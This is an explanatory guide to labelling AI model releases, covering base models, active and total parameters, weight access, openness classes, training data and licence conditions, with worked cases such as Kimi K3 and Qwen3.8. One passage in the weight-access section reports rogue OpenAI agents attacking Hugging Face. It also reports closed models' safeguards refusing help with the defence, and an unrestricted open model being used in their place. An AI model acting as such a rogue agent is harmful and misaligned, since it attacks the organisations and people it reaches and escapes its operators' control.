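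A label should use "base model" only for a model whose weights the new one inherited. If shared techniques or borrowed code also counted, the term would soon apply to nearly every model. Huxiu's list of models that rest on Chinese ones includes Sarvam AI, an Indian company that said it had trained from scratch. The evidence is that Sarvam AI used a memory-saving design and a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek had made popular, but anyone can use those published techniques without DeepSeek's weights. Huxiu also reports that three of the five finalists in South Korea's national model competition had used Chinese components or code, and that one, Upstage, had left some of the Chinese company Zhipu's copyright marks in place. Borrowed code needs the right notices, even though it doesn't count as a base model.

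Distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of another model, are harder to classify. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen further trained on answers from DeepSeek R1. Its base model is Qwen, although its name begins with "DeepSeek". A careful vendor would add "trained on outputs of DeepSeek R1", since a buyer may care about that too.

### Why buyers ask where a model came from

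In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the US Treasury Secretary and the White House science adviser suggested sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. RedMonk links the proposal to what it calls unsubstantiated accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models. A trade association of small startups objected within two days. Two days after that, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restrictions on open models, with Microsoft, IBM, Dell and Hugging Face among the signatories. Google and OpenAI signed a day later, and by the end of the week 235 companies had signed. Anthropic was notably absent from the first list.

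Such a ban would affect many users. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese models' share of enterprise usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% by the summer of 2026. Businesses that use OpenRouter have gone out of their way to choose among models, so they probably aren't typical. Hugging Face puts Chinese models at 41% of downloads from its site over the year to spring 2026.

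What would count as a Chinese model is much less clear. Composer 2 comes from an American company and Rakuten AI 3.0 from a Japanese one, but both started from Chinese weights. A rule based only on the developer's nationality would miss both, while one based on the origin of the weights would cover products whose customers don't know it applies to them. Whether or not a ban is sensible, a buyer can prepare for either rule only if the label names the base model.

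American models also carry a political risk for buyers in other countries. Huxiu reports that in June 2026 the White House ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and that Anthropic disabled both and gave users 90 minutes to move their work. Fable 5 was available worldwide again in July, after less than three weeks, according to Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户* (2026), which uses the episode to explain why governments want open models to build on. According to a count it cites from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the number of government-backed projects that train locally on open weights more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026.

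The host and the developer expose a buyer to different risks. A host can cut off access, and it receives the text its customers send. The developer of a downloaded model can do neither, but the buyer still takes on the tendencies and gaps from the model's training, and any legal restrictions tied to its origin.

### Proving who published the files

A vendor field is useful only if the files came from the publisher it names. Hugging Face marks some company accounts as verified, including those of more than 30% of the Fortune 500. Rakuten's page has this mark next to a link to the company's website, which is reasonable evidence that Rakuten controls the account. The mark doesn't cover copies under other accounts, such as a Rakuten AI 3.0 repository whose card still has the line "Developed by: Rakuten Group, Inc." That line may be true of the model, but a downloader has to trust the uploader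 that nobody has altered the weights.

Digital signatures solve this problem. The publisher runs the files through a hash function, which turns them into a short string that changes if even one bit of the files changes. The publisher then signs the string with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone who downloads the files, from any site, can compute the string again and check it against the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the files are exactly those that the holder of the private key signed.

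The downloader still needs to know whose key it is. The publisher can post the public key on its own website, or a trusted third party can issue a certificate that ties the key to the company's name. Someone who steals the signing key can sign files as the publisher until the owner revokes it. Compressing a model changes its files, so the original signature no longer matches, and whoever compressed it has to sign the new version under their own name as its publisher.

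A signature proves who published a model but doesn't show how the model was made. If Rakuten had signed its first upload, the signature would have been genuine and DeepSeek's name would still have been missing. A verified badge can make readers forget that the publisher should also disclose the base model.

### Total and active parameters

The parameter count is the number of weights in a model, usually given in billions (B) or trillions (T). Many models use every parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). In a mixture-of-experts model, however, some layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 256 experts to pick from. The active parameters are those in the chosen experts plus those that every token passes through.

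| Model | Total | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30B | 3B | 10% |
| Rakuten AI 2.0 | 47B | 13B | 28% |
| humain-m3 | 428B | 23B | 5% |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | 671B | 37B | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04T | 32B | 3% |

A label needs both the active and the total parameter count. The active count mostly determines how much calculation each token takes, and therefore speed and running cost. The total determines how much memory the model needs, because the router may pick different experts for the next token and all of them have to be loaded. Kimi K2.5 has about 55% more parameters than Rakuten AI 3.0 but needs less calculation per token. If a vendor gave only the active count, readers could think a trillion-parameter model would run on a good desktop computer. The total alone would make the same model look slower than it is.

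### From parameters to gigabytes

To turn a count into a file size, one also needs the numerical precision, which is the number of bits that each parameter takes up. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values and four bits only 16. Converting a model to fewer bits, known as quantisation, makes it smaller and usually a little less accurate. The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight:

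- 27 billion parameters at 16 bits: 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB
- 27 billion parameters at 4 bits: 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB
- 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits: 2.8 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 TB

Whether Qwen3.8-27B fits on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory depends on the numerical precision of its weights. Even the 4-bit version of Kimi K3 would fill nearly sixty of those cards.

Actual files are somewhat larger than the formula suggests. *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, the compressed version of Rakuten's model, stores each parameter in four bits, but every group of 16 parameters also shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which restores some of the lost accuracy. That adds half a bit per parameter, for 4.5 bits in all, so 671 billion parameters take about 377 GB instead of 336 GB. The publisher also kept a few sensitive parts of the network at higher precision, which adds a little more. Kimi K3's files fit the same pattern,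 taking up 1.56 TB for 2.8 trillion parameters, or just under 4.5 bits each.

These figures are for the weights alone. A running model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text it is processing and the number of users. A vendor can't give a single figure for this memory, but it can state the precision and total size of the published files so that readers know the minimum memory needed.

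### Sizes in model names

Most people look for a model's size in its name, but names are unreliable. "Qwen 3.8" covers a 27B model and a 2.4T model, which is about 89 times larger. At 4 bits, their weights take up 13.5 GB and 1.2 TB respectively. Even specialists mix up the names. RedMonk describes the 27B release as one size of "Qwen 3.8-Max", a name eWeek uses only for the large model.

Some developers put numbers in the name, in several incompatible ways. NVIDIA's "30B-A3B" is the clearest, meaning 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. Rakuten AI 2.0, which Rakuten (2025) released in the "8x7B" format, has 47 billion parameters, not 56 billion, because its eight experts share the rest of the network and multiplying eight by seven counts the shared parts eight times.

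A parameter count is better than a word like "small" or "large", whose meaning depends on which models the speaker has in mind. Sakana AI's "Small" model has 30 billion parameters, eleven times as many as the largest of Ai2's Olmicro models. It is small compared with Kimi K3 but far larger than what most people download. Hugging Face reports that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

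Rounding can also mislead readers about a model's size. Moonshot AI's "3T-class" overstates Kimi K3's parameter count by 200 billion. Rakuten's "approximately 700 billion" is 29 billion above the 671 billion on its own model card. Rounding by 4% is normal in a press release, but here it also hid a number that many developers would have recognised as DeepSeek V3's. Three significant figures are enough to avoid this. Automatic metadata also needs checking, because people copy templates. The complete example in the *model.yaml* specification gives the size of an 8B model as "1B", presumably a leftover placeholder.

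For Rakuten AI 3.0, a good size entry would be "671B total, 37B active per token". If people can download the files, the vendor should also give their precision and size.

### When the vendor withholds the figure

Customers of a closed model such as Claude Fable 5.2 can't count its parameters. Unless Anthropic publishes the number, the size field should read "not disclosed by Anthropic", with the date the label writer checked. If the field were empty, a reader couldn't tell whether the vendor had withheld the number or the label writer had overlooked it.

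The size of a base model is sometimes a good estimate for the model built on it. Composer 2 is closed, but Cursor has said that it started from a model with 1.04T parameters, 32B of them active. Cursor also trained some extra layers to make the model respond faster, so the total is probably slightly higher. A fair entry for its size is "about 1.04T, from the base model".

When there is no such lead, people often estimate size from speed or price, and the estimates can be badly wrong. Speed depends mainly on the active parameters and the host's hardware, so ranking Kimi K2.5 and Rakuten AI 3.0 by speed on identical machines could easily put their total sizes in the wrong order. Price is also unreliable because it depends on profit margins, discounts and what customers will pay, as well as size. RedMonk puts Kimi K3's cost at about a third of Fable 5's. If price were proportional to size, Fable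 5 would have 8.4 trillion parameters, but there is no reason to believe that. Composer 2.5 sells for only $0.50 per million input tokens, even though its base model has a trillion parameters.

An estimate can still help someone compare models, provided that readers can't mistake it for the vendor's own figure. The label should keep "not disclosed" as the entry and put the estimate after it, along with who made it, the date, the method and a range. If the vendor later publishes the count, the label writer should replace the estimate with it rather than average the two.

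## Stating access to weights, code and data

The next two fields of the label describe what outsiders can obtain. Weight access matters to people who want to run the model, and source availability matters to people who want to know how the developer made it.

### Five values for weight access

| Value | What a user can do | What the vendor still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Nothing, unless the developer employs them | Everything |
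| Chat product | Type requests into an app or website and read the answers | Version, settings, price and continued access |
| API | Send requests from other software and build products on the answers | The weights, price and continued access |
| Download after approval | Apply for the files, then do everything in the next row | Who gets the files from the vendor |
| Free download | Run, inspect and fine-tune the model on any suitable hardware, and keep a copy | The terms of the licence |

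"Internal only" is for models that a company uses or describes but doesn't offer to anyone else, and it's easy to apply too widely. RedMonk says Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because attackers could have used it to find and exploit software flaws. But Mythos 5 had outside users, and the White House ordered Anthropic to cut off the foreign ones in June 2026. The entry for such a model should include how customers access it, followed by "selected customers only".

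The difference between a chat product and an API matters most to developers and testers. A tester with API access can send ten thousand questions overnight, usually with the same settings each time. Someone with only a chat window has to type the questions in and may not notice when the vendor changes the model behind it. Neither can see whether the vendor alters, filters or replaces prompts and outputs, and *The Model Openness Framework* criticises vendors for disclosing little about this. Some vendors let API customers fine-tune a model on the vendor's machines, and "API with fine-tuning" is a good entry for those models.

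Users who download a model's weights can run it without the vendor. The Open Source Initiative points out that they can do so locally for the cost of hardware and electricity, or hire any hosting company. RedMonk reports that when rogue OpenAI agents were attacking Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then turned to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it without restrictions. Attackers have the same freedom, because a vendor can't monitor what people do with weights on their own machines.

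"Download after approval" covers models such as Llama, for which Meta requires a consent form. Approval may be a formality or a real review, so the entry should name who decides and what applicants have to agree to. The approval step applies only to the vendor's own copy. If the licence allows redistribution, anyone with the files can post them somewhere without a form, and the label for that copy would be "free download".

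Other scales continue past free download. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes Irene Solaiman's six-step gradient from fully closed to fully open. The top steps of the *International AI Safety Report*'s scale depend on code, data and use restrictions as well as weights. A release label has separate fields for these, so the weight access field can stop at "free download". BLOOM and Qwen3.8-27B have the same weight access entry but differ in the next two fields.

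### Dating the entry

Vendors often announce a model as open before anyone can download it. RedMonk has tracked the delay between the announcement and the release of the weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on the day it announced them, released those of Llama 3.1 after 96 days, and never released those of Behemoth, a later model in the series. In spring 2026 it announced Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, as a closed model "not suitable for open sourcing". In early August it announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, with an Apache licence and weights "coming soon". Before those weights appeared, Meta announced a newer version, again with weights to follow "soon".

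Chinese developers typically publish weights within 10 to 14 days, according to RedMonk, while American developers have frequently taken a hundred days or more, if they published at all. RedMonk gives dates only for Meta, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much delays vary and can't reliably predict the delay for a particular release. Delays go back to at least 2019, when OpenAI held back the weights of GPT-2 for nine months, partly out of concern about spam. RedMonk thinks that safety reviews explained most of the early delays and that commercial motives, including the fear that competitors will distil the model, explain most of the recent ones.

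A buyer can usually wait two weeks for weights, but a hospital that had to keep patient records on its own computers, and chose Muse Glimmer in August for its size and Apache licence, would have had nothing to install. Without a date, Muse Glimmer's label would have looked much like the label for Qwen3.8-27B, which people could download.

The entry should therefore give the current access and the date it began, followed by any promised access. For Kimi K3 that is "free download since July 2026". For Muse Glimmer, the right entry on the day RedMonk published its figures would have been "weights announced August 2026, not yet released (checked 3 September 2026)". The same format works if a vendor takes the files down, which affects only people who don't already have them.

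### The Model Openness Framework as a checklist

Source availability covers many parts, and a vendor who fills in the field from memory will forget some. *The Model Openness Framework* is a good checklist. The Linux Foundation published it in March 2024, and the October 2024 version lists 17 components in three classes. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that the Open Source Initiative used 11 of these components in its proposed definition.

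The framework separates completeness, which is how many of the components a vendor has released, from openness, which is whether each component has an open licence. The word "open" usually covers both. *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), an IBM engineer's presentation of the framework, treats openness as a yes-or-no property of each component.

Class III, called Open Model, is the lowest. It requires:

- the architecture, meaning the code that defines the network's layers and how they connect;
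- the final weights;
- a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card.

Sample outputs are optional. Le Hors says Class III is enough to use the model without restriction, fine-tune it and build a product on it.

Class II, Open Tooling, adds the training code, the deployment code, the evaluation code and data, and supporting libraries, which Le Hors marks as optional. With these, an outsider can follow the training process and check the vendor's benchmark claims.

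Class I, Open Science, adds a research paper, the training datasets, the code used to clean and format them, intermediate training checkpoints, and log files. Metadata, such as software versions, is optional. Someone with all of this can audit the model from end to end and train a similar one.

The detailed rules matter more to a label writer than the class names. "Training code" must include any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning code that changed the weights. A vendor may leave out standard benchmark questions but must name the test and its version. A detailed technical report can replace the research paper. The final weights must come with the optimizer state, if there is one. The training code uses this record to decide how far to move each weight, and without it nobody can resume training exactly where the developer stopped.

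Counts of the components vary. The paper's main table has 17 (seven, five and five across the three classes), or 18 with the configuration file that must accompany a release. Later passages of the same paper refer to 16, as does LF AI & Data's *The MOF in a Nutshell*. Le Hors reaches 17 by counting all checkpoints as one component and including the configuration file. These differences don't change the classes, but a score such as "12 of 17" on a label would be hard to interpret, so it's better to list the components.

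### How the Model Openness Tool assigns a class

The Model Openness Tool is a website that applies the framework. The person submitting a model enters its name, organisation, parameter count and base model, then chooses a licence for each component from a menu. A menu left blank means that the vendor hasn't released the component. The tool checks each licence against the types that the framework accepts for code, data or documentation, and gives the model the highest class in which every required component passes. It also produces a badge for the vendor's project page.

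Each class includes the requirements of the one below, and the lowest class requires a data card. A developer who released the weights, the code, all the data and a thousand checkpoints but forgot the card would therefore get no class. This is mostly a nuisance, since the card would be easy to write, but it means that "unclassified" could describe either an almost complete release or only a weights file.

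The paper is inconsistent about components with restrictive licences. One step of its procedure gives a model the highest class whose required components all have open licences, so a model whose training code was published for non-commercial use only would still be in Class III. But under the previous step, a model with incompatible licences can't be classified, and another passage allows a vendor to drop to a lower class by removing a component, provided everything left is open. On this stricter reading, a vendor would do better to delete the training code than to share it on limited terms, which can't have been intended.

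The table of accepted licences exempts datasets, which can have any licence or none, but the paper's list of limitations refers to a requirement for open data licences. The exemption seems sensible for a framework about reproducibility, since researchers can study data that they aren't allowed to republish.

The tool depends on honest answers. No central authority classifies models, and the main safeguard is that other people can file disputes. Choosing a licence from the menu also doesn't show whether a component is complete. A vendor could select Apache 2.0 for "training code" after posting one script, and the tool would accept it.

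The tool's most useful feature for a release label is that it describes each component as released with a valid licence, released with an invalid licence, or unreleased. The framework's configuration file is less informative because it leaves out any component that has a custom licence. Kimi K3's weights wouldn't appear in it, so a reader couldn't tell from the file that anyone can download them.

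### Olmicro and Qwen3.8-27B, part by part

*Olmicro* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Ai2's technical report, lists more of the release than the announcement does, including the optimizer states, training logs and evaluation outputs. Qwen describes its 27B repository as model weights and configuration files. In the table, "not listed" means that those descriptions don't mention the part. It may still exist elsewhere, so a label writer would have to look for it.

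| Class | Component | Olmicro | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Architecture | Yes, with the training code | Configuration files only |
| III | Final weights | Yes, with optimizer state | Yes; optimizer state not listed |
| III | Technical report | Yes | Not listed |
| III | Evaluation results | Yes, with outputs | Not listed |
| III | Model card | Not listed | Yes |
| III | Data card | Not listed | Not listed |
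| III | Sample outputs (optional) | Evaluation outputs | Not listed |
| II | Training code | Yes | Not listed |
| II | Deployment code | Not listed | Not listed |
| II | Evaluation code | Yes | Not listed |
| II | Evaluation data | Not listed; standard benchmarks are exempt | Not listed |
| II | Supporting libraries (optional) | Not listed | Not listed |
| I | Research paper | Technical report can stand in | Not listed |
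| I | Training data | Yes | Not listed |
| I | Data preparation code | Not listed separately | Not listed |
| I | Intermediate checkpoints | Yes, 1,707, with logs | Not listed |
| I | Metadata (optional) | Not listed | Not listed |

Olmicro has the parts that vendors usually withhold, and the unlisted parts are mostly routine. Ai2's record suggests that these parts exist. For the first OLMo in 2024, Ai2's *Open Language Model* listed the code that produced the training data, the deployment code, the evaluation code and more than 500 checkpoints per model. If the same is true of Olmicro, it belongs in Class I.

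Qwen3.8-27B can't get beyond Class III without training code, and it reaches Class III only if Alibaba has also published the architecture code, a data card, a technical report and evaluation results under open licences. A model with a fully permissive licence can therefore fail the framework's lowest class because a document such as the data card is missing. Kimi K3 has a technical report, but the custom licence on its weights rules out every class.

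Olmicro's release is also incomplete. Park notes that Ai2 reports results from further training of the models, including 77.3% on a set of 500 mathematics problems for the 2.7B model, but hasn't released the further-trained models or the code that produced them. This doesn't count against the five base models, because the missing code wasn't used to make them. But a label that just said "training code: yes" would be accurate for the released files and still mislead a reader who wanted to download the model that scored 77.3% or repeat its exact training.

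Olmo 3, the larger family from 2025, went further in this respect. The Decoder reports that Ai2 released Dolma 3, the six-trillion-token dataset used to train it, and the Dolci suite for fine-tuning the models' reasoning. "Olmo" is therefore no more precise on a label than "Qwen 3.8". Ai2 also described Olmicro as the first of four releases in one week, so a label writer who notes that the further-trained models are missing should date that note.

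### The dispute over training data

Vendors hold back training data more than any other part of a release, and people disagree about whether a model without its data can be open source. Contributors to the Open Source Initiative's forum argued about this in the thread *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]* while the organization was drafting its definition of open source AI.

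One contributor, like inno3, compared the data and training code to source code and the weights to a compiled program. If every compiled copy of PostgreSQL, an open source database, disappeared, the contributor argued, programmers could compile it again at once, but outsiders couldn't rebuild Llama's weights if every copy were lost, because they have neither the data nor the training code. The contributor accepted the label "open weights" for Llama, but not "open source".

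This argument is strong if source code means whatever people need to rebuild the product, but weaker if it means the form in which people prefer to make changes, since most people who modify a model fine-tune its weights without using the original data. Rebuilding is also less exact for models than for databases. The proposal's author pointed out that even two batches of the same chip may give different results, so a second training run would produce a similar model with different weights.

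However, many developers have no right to publish their training data. It may include copyrighted text or personal information that European privacy law protects, and a dataset that is legal to publish in one country may be illegal to publish in another. The proposal's author gave the example of medical data that researchers had gathered ethically and therefore had to protect. If open source AI required developers to publish all their training data, a model trained on those records could never qualify, even if its developers shared everything else.

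Such reasons are hard to separate from self-interested ones. Another contributor listed four reasons for keeping data private: law, ethics, commercial secrecy, and cost or technical limits. They added that a company could disguise a commercial reason as an ethical one. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because the evidence is in data they can't see.

The Open Source Initiative accepts data information, a sufficiently detailed description of the training data, in place of the data themselves, whatever the developer's reason for withholding them. The G7 accepts such a description only for data that the developer can't share. A company that owns all its training data can therefore keep them secret and still call the model open source under the Initiative's rule, but not under the G7's.

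The forum proposal resembles the G7's exception but adds a way to enforce it, which the G7 text lacks. Models with public data would be labelled D+, and those with a legitimate reason for withholding data would be labelled D−. To claim D−, a developer would publish a completed checklist of reasons, and would lose the right to the licence if any answer proved false. The author conceded that someone who needs the exception probably can't fully prove that they deserve it, and compared the checklist to open source projects accepting a contributor's signed statement that they own their code. A critic replied that if a D+ claim turned out to be false, people who had built on the model could suddenly face legal trouble. Still, it is easier to punish a developer for a false public statement than for saying nothing.

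One critic warned that a developer could publish a harmless dataset and train the model on another. "Training data released" on a label is therefore the vendor's claim until somebody tests it, for example by retraining a small version of the model.

### What each position allows a researcher to do

The Open Source Initiative cites an experiment in which researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data, and says this was possible only because Olmo is open source AI. That is partly right, and the details of the experiment show what each kind of access adds.

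With weights alone, a researcher can fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B on invented facts and test how long it retains them as training continues. A version of the experiment is therefore possible on any open-weights model. But it starts from a finished model, and the researcher can't continue training on the original mixture of data or tell whether that data already included something similar. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, calls the final weights a "shallow snapshot" of the training process.

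With data information and training code, the researcher could assemble a similar dataset, train a new model on it and insert the facts wherever they liked. This would show how models of that kind learn, but not how often a particular sentence appeared in the original model's training data, which someone would need to know to explain why that model repeats it word for word. Few laboratories could afford to train a large model in any case.

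With the full data and the checkpoints, a researcher can resume the original training run from a chosen point, add new facts, and continue with the developer's data. They can then compare the altered model with the developer's own later checkpoints, which never saw the new facts. Ai2 estimates that training Olmicro 2.7B takes about a week on 16 computers with eight graphics chips each, and a researcher who starts from a checkpoint near the end avoids most of that computing. Olmicro also restarts the optimizer at the beginning of each of its three training stages, so researchers can try a different second stage from any first-stage checkpoint.

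The Olmo study used the full training dataset, but a model can meet the Initiative's definition of open source AI with only a description of its training data. The study therefore supports a higher standard than the Initiative's. A researcher couldn't tell from the label "open source AI" whether they could repeat the study, but they could from "full training data and intermediate checkpoints".

### Recording a partial release

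Most vendors who release more than weights still withhold some of the code or data. The label can list what is available and then name the most important missing part.

- Write "training code" without qualification only if it covers every stage that produced the published weights, including data preparation. Otherwise name the stages, as in "reinforcement learning code only".
- Separate the code that made the model from tools for people who want to modify it. A script that helps customers to fine-tune a model may have played no part in the developer's own training.
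- Use "data information" only for the full account that the G7 and the Open Source Initiative have in mind. A sentence about "publicly available sources" is a brief description, and the label should call it that.
- If a part has a restrictive licence, list it as available and restricted. Leaving it out would make the release look smaller than it is.

Labels should also distinguish general-purpose software from a model's training code. In *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, Wiggers (2026) announced Ai2's open framework for training mixture-of-experts models of up to trillions of parameters and described it as one of the systems behind the next generation of Olmo. Anyone can use the framework, but it becomes the training code for a particular model only when the developer adds that model's settings and data preparation. The communication library that Moonshot AI released with Kimi K3 is even further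 from being training code, because it only moves data between machines. K3's label should name the library but not count it as training code.

| Release | Source availability field |
|---|---|
| Olmicro | Training code, training data, logs and 1,707 checkpoints; code for further training not released (checked 1 December 2026) |
| Llama | Fine-tuning scripts for users; training code not released |
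| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning code; rest of the training code not released |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Weights and configuration files only; no training code or data |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | None released |

A vendor could add the framework's class and version after the list, as in "Class I (Model Openness Framework, October 2024)". The class alone wouldn't be enough, because Llama and DeepSeek would both fall below Class II even though, as the table shows, their vendors withhold different things. Someone trying to reproduce DeepSeek's reinforcement learning has code to start from, but for Llama there are only tools for changing the finished model.

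## Stating the licence

Someone who has downloaded a model's files still needs permission to use them. The licence field records what the vendor permits. It should give the licence's exact name, its type, and any condition that would stop some readers from using the model.

### From the licence file to the label

A label writer can fill in the field in four steps:

1. Open the licence text that came with the weights. The announcement and the tag on the hosting page are only summaries, and whoever typed them may have made a mistake. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*, for example, confirmed the Apache 2.0 licence in the licence file as well as on the model card.
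2. Look for the same text on the SPDX list and copy its identifier.
3. Decide which type of licence it is.
4. List each condition that would stop a particular reader, with the exact figures.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, publishes a list of licences with a short identifier for each, such as "MIT" or "Apache-2.0". Each identifier refers to one specific text. For a text that isn't on the list, the label writer can make up an identifier beginning with "LicenseRef-". The Linux Foundation's Dolan (2026) suggested "LicenseRef-OpenMDW-1.1" in *For Approval* for a new licence that SPDX had not yet listed.

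| Type | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Almost any use, if people who pass the model on keep the notices | Apache-2.0 |
| Copyleft | Any use, but people who distribute modified versions must use the same terms | GPL-3.0-only |
| Non-commercial | Use without a commercial purpose | CC-BY-NC-4.0 |
| Use-restricted | Any use that is not on a list of forbidden ones | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M |
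| Custom | Whatever one vendor decided for its own models | Kimi K3 License |
| None | Nothing that the vendor has put in writing | A model page with no licence |

Permissive and copyleft licences rarely need explaining on a label, because company lawyers already know them and readers can use the identifier to find the text. If a licence is labelled "custom", the label also has to give the conditions, because the word indicates only who wrote the terms. If there is no licence, the label should state that too, since many people take a public download as permission.

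One release may need several licence entries. Caldeira (2025) explains in *Simplifying AI Model Licensing with OpenMDW* that a vendor has to consider which licences suit which kinds of component. A licence for written documents can suit the model card but not the training code.

### Edited MIT licences

Around 2002, the developers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, made MIT its only licence. In *OSI approved the curl license*, the project's founder, Stenberg (2026), recalls changing the wording very slightly at about that time, for reasons nobody remembers. Decades later, SPDX gave the edited text its own identifier, "curl". Stenberg strongly advises other projects against editing a licence's wording like this.

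Stenberg's edit barely changed what people could do with curl, but Moonshot AI's edit for Kimi K2 required large commercial products to display the model's name. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of licence texts, lists K2's licence separately from MIT. Mistral AI has also released models under a "Modified MIT License", and RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* concludes that the two companies' changes leave their licences neither MIT nor open source. People may disagree about whether K2's licence is open source, but labelling it "MIT" is wrong because the MIT licence has no condition about displaying a name. "Modified MIT" can refer to different licences, so a lawyer who has approved one vendor's version still has to review the next vendor's.

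Moonshot AI dropped "MIT" from the name of the K3 licence but kept much of the MIT wording. The text still opens by granting permission "to deal in the Software without restriction", and a reader who recognises that phrase could easily stop reading before the conditions. The most important condition applies to a "Model as a Service" business, which the licence defines as giving outsiders access to a language model with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. The definition excludes building the model into specific features of a product and passing requests on to a model that someone else hosts.

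The requirement to get Moonshot AI's agreement above $20 million in revenue covers more than the service itself. A retailer that also runs a small business renting out language models would need the agreement even to use K3 for its shop's product search. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. In effect, those platforms would have to negotiate with Moonshot AI to offer K3.

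### Limits on size, place and purpose

The older Qwen licence and the K3 licence both have a threshold of 100 million monthly users. A company above the threshold needed Alibaba's express authorisation to use a model commercially under the older Qwen licence, but only has to display a name under the K3 licence. The label "restrictions above 100 million users" would be accurate for both licences but would not show which requirement applies.

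Meta's threshold is higher and is measured at a fixed time. Under the Llama 3 licence, a company must ask Meta for a licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. By that wording, a company that passes 700 million only after the release doesn't need to ask, and one that was above the threshold at the release must ask even if its audience has since shrunk.

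Llama 4 added a regional limit. Its licence withholds the rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies with their main place of business there. The clause depends on where the licensee is based, so a company in Texas can have the rights and a company in Berlin can't, wherever their servers are. In the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, Gabriel Toscano, a public policy student at Duke University, incorrectly describes the clause as a ban on use within the EU. A label that reads only "Free for commercial use under 700 million users" would omit the regional limit, which the Berlin company needs to know about.

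Other licences restrict what people do with a model. The best-known family is OpenRAIL, short for Open & Responsible AI Licenses. An OpenRAIL licence lets people use, modify and share a model, including commercially, but it forbids certain uses, and anyone who shares a copy must pass on those restrictions. BLOOM has a licence of this kind. A similar custom licence for early DeepSeek models ruled out military use "in any way", content meant to harm people through false information, and fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. An insurer that let the model cancel policies without human review would probably break the last rule.

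RedMonk thinks OpenRAIL licences share many of the values of permissive ones, and for most users their lists of restricted uses would change nothing. But "open" in the name misleads an army contractor considering a licence with a military clause. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, argues in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that such restrictions may be well intended but "are difficult to interpret". For example, a nurse's employer would have to guess whether a model that summarises symptoms for the nurse breaks a rule about medical advice.

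Some vendors keep the forbidden uses in a separate document. Google's Gemma licence incorporates a prohibited use policy published on a website, and xAI's licence for Grok 2 allows commercial use only to companies that follow its acceptable use policy. Toscano points out that vendors can change such pages later. The Grok 2 licence is also revocable, and it forbids using the model's outputs to train most other AI models. A label for a model with a separate policy should give the date the writer read the policy, and a cautious company will save a copy.

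### Which models could a company with 150 million users deploy?

Suppose a photo-sharing company in Paris has 150 million monthly users and earns $10 million a month, or $120 million a year. It wants to add a feature that writes captions, and it does not sell access to language models.

| Release | May it run the model for this feature? | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No, because Anthropic doesn't release the weights | Buy access under Anthropic's terms |
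| Kimi K3 | Yes | Display "Kimi K3" prominently in the app |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | Follow Apache 2.0, which has no size threshold |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Probably | Credit the model; confirm the terms in the licence file |
| Olmicro | Yes, if its licence is Apache 2.0 like Olmo 3's | Confirm the licence file |

Kimi K3's display rule counts users of the whole product, so the company's user count triggers it even if only a few thousand people use the caption writer. The caption writer looks like a specific feature, so the company doesn't need a separate agreement. If it replaced the caption writer with a general chatbot, its lawyers would have to decide whether the chatbot was still a feature or counted as access to the model. The licence exempts use through Moonshot AI or one of its certified partners, so the company could avoid both conditions by using K3 that way.

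The company could lose this permission if its business changed. If it began selling other firms an interface to a language model, it would have a Model as a Service business with revenue far above $20 million, and it would need Moonshot AI's agreement for the caption writer as well.

According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the custom licence on the 2.4T Qwen model requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to give credit. That requirement would apply here. The separate agreement for large hosting services and coding assistants wouldn't, because a caption writer is neither. The company's lawyers should confirm both points in the licence file.

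The same company would face different terms under other licences. It is well below Llama 3's threshold, but it has no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models because it is based in Paris. It would need Alibaba's permission to use a model under the older Qwen licence. If its staff used Kimi K3 only to sort customer complaints, neither the display rule nor the agreement would apply, because the K3 licence exempts internal use. The label "Commercial use: yes" omits these conditions.

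### Whether copyright covers weights

A vendor needs a legal right to impose any of these conditions, and whether it has one for weights is unsettled. For software, copyright clearly provides that right. It protects the code programmers write, and the owner can let others copy the code on conditions. Someone who copies it and ignores the conditions infringes the copyright, even if they never signed anything.

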